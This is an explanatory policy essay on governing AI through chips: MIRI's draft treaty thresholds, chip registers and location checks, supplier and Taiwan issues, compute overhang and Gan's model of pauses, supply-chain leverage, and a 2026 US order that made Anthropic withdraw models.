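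The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so someone below the threshold could hardly break the ban by accident or in secret. The threshold would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Inspectors would also monitor factories that make HBM and AI processors, and the packaging and assembly that follow. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement therefore needs TSMC, the memory makers and ASML, as well as the governments of the United States and China, which would run it jointly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is willing to do this yet.

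### If a supplier's government refuses

Location checks depend least on the cooperation of foreign governments because Nvidia is already subject to American law. A register depends on it more because it needs records from companies in Taiwan and South Korea. Washington could demand those records by claiming jurisdiction over products made with American technology, but such claims can take years of negotiation, as they did with the Dutch over older lithography machines.

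Taiwan poses a particular problem for the treaty because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could probably work for chip factories if Taiwan wanted one.

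Taiwan might not want it because another part of the draft would require both Washington and Beijing to consent to any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members. Read literally, that would let China block the delivery of a Dutch EUV machine to TSMC, and the United States could keep refusing such machines to China. The clause could freeze the present distribution of chipmaking, to the benefit of whoever is ahead, and it would give Beijing a veto over Taiwan's most important industry.

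### If production spreads or China supplies itself

A register would still work if chipmaking spread to more countries, as long as the same companies ran the factories. TSMC's Arizona factories add a second government, but they report to the same head office. A new Samsung or Intel production line would add one more company in a country that already cooperates with Washington. As long as three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), auditors could also use memory shipments to catch a factory that under-reported its output.

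The register would weaken if new producers appeared in countries that refused to report. An American-led register would already miss Huawei's processors, and Chinese-made HBM would remove the check on memory too. Location checks could also make Huawei's untracked chips more attractive to foreign buyers, once Huawei has enough to export.

How much these gaps matter depends on the register's purpose. A government that only wants to know who might train a leading model is looking for tens of thousands of chips, so missing a few hundred matters little. Enforcing MIRI's treaty would require tracking those few hundred too. If just 1% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 went missing, whoever had it could reach the banned $10^{24}$ operations in about a day.

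Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000, which could break the ban in 12 days. They would rely on surprise inspections, whistleblowers and sales records to find the smaller sites. China's own factories would be a smaller problem under the treaty than under an American-led register, because China would be a member and have to admit inspectors.

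### If a shock removes the supplier

A blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of most new AI chips, but a register of existing chips would still work. It would be harder to keep accurate, since scarce chips would be worth more to smugglers. Location checks would spread only as new processors replaced old ones, so a halt in production would leave most chips in use untracked.

A blockade would remove one of the treaty's main incentives. Scher and colleagues expect some countries to join because only members could buy AI chips, but that offer is worth little when there are no chips to sell. The United States would also be unable to use the threat of withholding chips. Export controls do not stop Chinese factories from producing chips, so those factories would have a larger share of whatever output remained.

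### If progress depends less on new chips

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues put the reduction at about threefold, so a limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate to remain equally strict. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single chip after

$$\frac{\ln 16}{\ln 3} \approx 2.5\ \text{years}$$

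and ordinary computers some time later. This is why the draft treaty also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Its drafters count on the small number of people able to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, whom inspectors could interview. That is a weaker safeguard now that AI systems do a growing share of the research themselves.

Sastry and colleagues answer part of this objection. If more compute still produces better models, the most capable ones will continue to come from a few companies with very large data centres. A register would still help to monitor those companies, even as older capabilities came to need too little compute for it to track. It would not help much if developers learned to train across many small sites, or if the danger came from a fixed level of ability that a model trained with little compute could reach.

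Location checks control where new chips go, so they lose force when developers can make progress with chips they already own.

### Compute overhang

A cap on training does not stop factories from making chips, and the compute that builds up during the cap is called compute overhang. If the world's compute keeps growing by a factor $g$ a year and the cap lasts $n$ years, the largest possible training run when it ends is about $g^n$ times the size possible when it began. At the 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, a two-year cap would allow an 11-fold jump. Companies could use the new chips to serve customers during the cap and switch them to training when it ended.

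*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when an AI developer resumes work after a pause. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan assumes that this period would last 18 months without a pause, that compute doubles every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The 18-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

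The same equations can be used to compare a pause with a chip shortage. The table assumes that each lasts for the first 12 months and that if compute growth stops, it resumes from where it left off.

| First 12 months | End of the period | Research speed at the end, compared with no interruption |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | Month 18 | Same |
| Research pauses, chips keep arriving | Month 23 | 35% faster |
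| Research pauses, no new chips | Month 30 | Same |
| Research continues, no new chips | Month 25 | 25% slower |

Pausing research for a year delays the endpoint by only about five months if chips keep arriving, because the developer resumes with four times the compute. A year without new chips delays it by about seven months, even though research continues, because the developer has no stock of extra chips to speed up the work afterwards.

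Catching up faster is not necessarily more dangerous in Gan's model. Some of the risk comes from operating a dangerous model, so it grows with the time spent at each level of ability. The rest comes from each advance, no matter how long it takes. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the developer waits while its model is fairly safe and then spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

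That result assumes that a faster advance is no riskier than a slow one. If speed gives people less time to notice problems, the overhang could make the pause harmful. The 75% also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan's case for pausing is stronger if developers use the time for safety work. If they switch their research compute to it for a year, and the work is as productive as the scenario assumes, the risk falls to about 20%.

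A regulator could also limit how fast developers progress after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a developer that waited a year could follow its original path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. The rule would have to stay in force after the pause ended, when the pressure to catch up would be greatest.

Limiting chip production would address the cause of the overhang. MIRI's draft treaty lets the governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, partly so that a country that quit could not quickly build something dangerous. But the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to a cap. If they did not, production would continue and the overhang would grow.

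Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways for governments to limit chip supply. A production quota would deliberately create a shortage, which would raise prices and anger chipmakers. If factories stopped expanding under the quota, supply might not grow for several years after it was lifted. With a compute reserve, governments would instead buy most of the leading chips and release them gradually. Factories would keep expanding, but the chips would lose value in storage, and governments would hold a large stock of computing power that could be put to use suddenly.

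### Resilience against leverage

Governing AI through chips works best when there are few suppliers, but relying on few suppliers is riskier for AI developers. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), written for the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, examines this conflict from the position of middle-sized countries. Its example of a country with leverage is the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

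Sim and colleagues find that the Dutch government has less usable leverage than ASML's monopoly suggests. The Netherlands depends for its security on the United States, which has shaped Dutch export decisions. ASML has only a few major customers for its EUV machines, so cutting one off could threaten the company itself. Restricting sales also gives the target a reason to replace ASML's machines. Sim and colleagues therefore recommend sharing the leverage with allies, keeping it as a deterrent and using it rarely.

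Adding a second or third supplier makes an input less likely to be lost, but also makes it harder to deny that input to a buyer. Suppose $n$ countries can each supply an input, each has a chance $p$ of losing its production in a given year, and each would refuse a particular buyer with probability $q$. If these chances are independent, all the suppliers fail with probability $p^n$, and all refuse with probability $q^n$. With $p$ at 5% and $q$ at 90%, adding a second supplier cuts the chance of losing the input from 5% to 0.25%, but cuts the chance of a complete refusal only from 90% to 81%. If the new suppliers are reluctant to refuse, with $q$ at 50%, two of them would both refuse only 25% of the time.

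Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia, aims to coordinate supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. The logic is roughly that allies would want to keep an accident in one country from disrupting supply from the others, while still acting together when they refuse to sell. Members could build more factories in more places and still agree not to sell to a rival.

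But the members face different risks. China cut off Japan's supply of high-purity tungsten in 2026 while continuing to supply South Korea, and a member that suffers such a penalty may decide that a joint refusal isn't worth it. Members with large sales to China also give up more when they refuse.

Resilience and leverage conflict only at the steps that the allies control. A second maker of EUV machines would protect chipmakers against a fire at ASML's mirror supplier, but would give China another company to approach. New gallium or rare-earth refineries would not reduce the allies' leverage, because China holds the leverage at those steps. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, supply is least concentrated in the ground and most concentrated at the refinery. More refineries outside China could therefore reduce dependence on Chinese refining.

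TSMC's factories abroad offer a compromise at the steps of the supply chain that the allies control. They protect against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, and a register would still have only one company to track. They do less to protect buyers from TSMC or from a government that controls it.

### Restricting a developer directly

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, without going through the chip supply chain. The models returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare, an American legal publication, described the government's new role in releasing models as a licensing system in practice.

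The order didn't require cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands or Nvidia. It also didn't depend on how many chips Anthropic had, so Anthropic couldn't have avoided it by stockpiling chips or improving its algorithms. A government that can give orders to a developer can stop a particular model, while refusing chips only makes future models harder to train.

But Washington could do this only because Anthropic is an American company that keeps its models on computers it controls. It could not withdraw Moonshot's Kimi models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can take back an open model after release, which Sim and colleagues give as a reason for countries such as Singapore to keep such models available. If Washington often withdraws American models, foreign customers will have more reason to choose models that it can't switch off, including Chinese ones.
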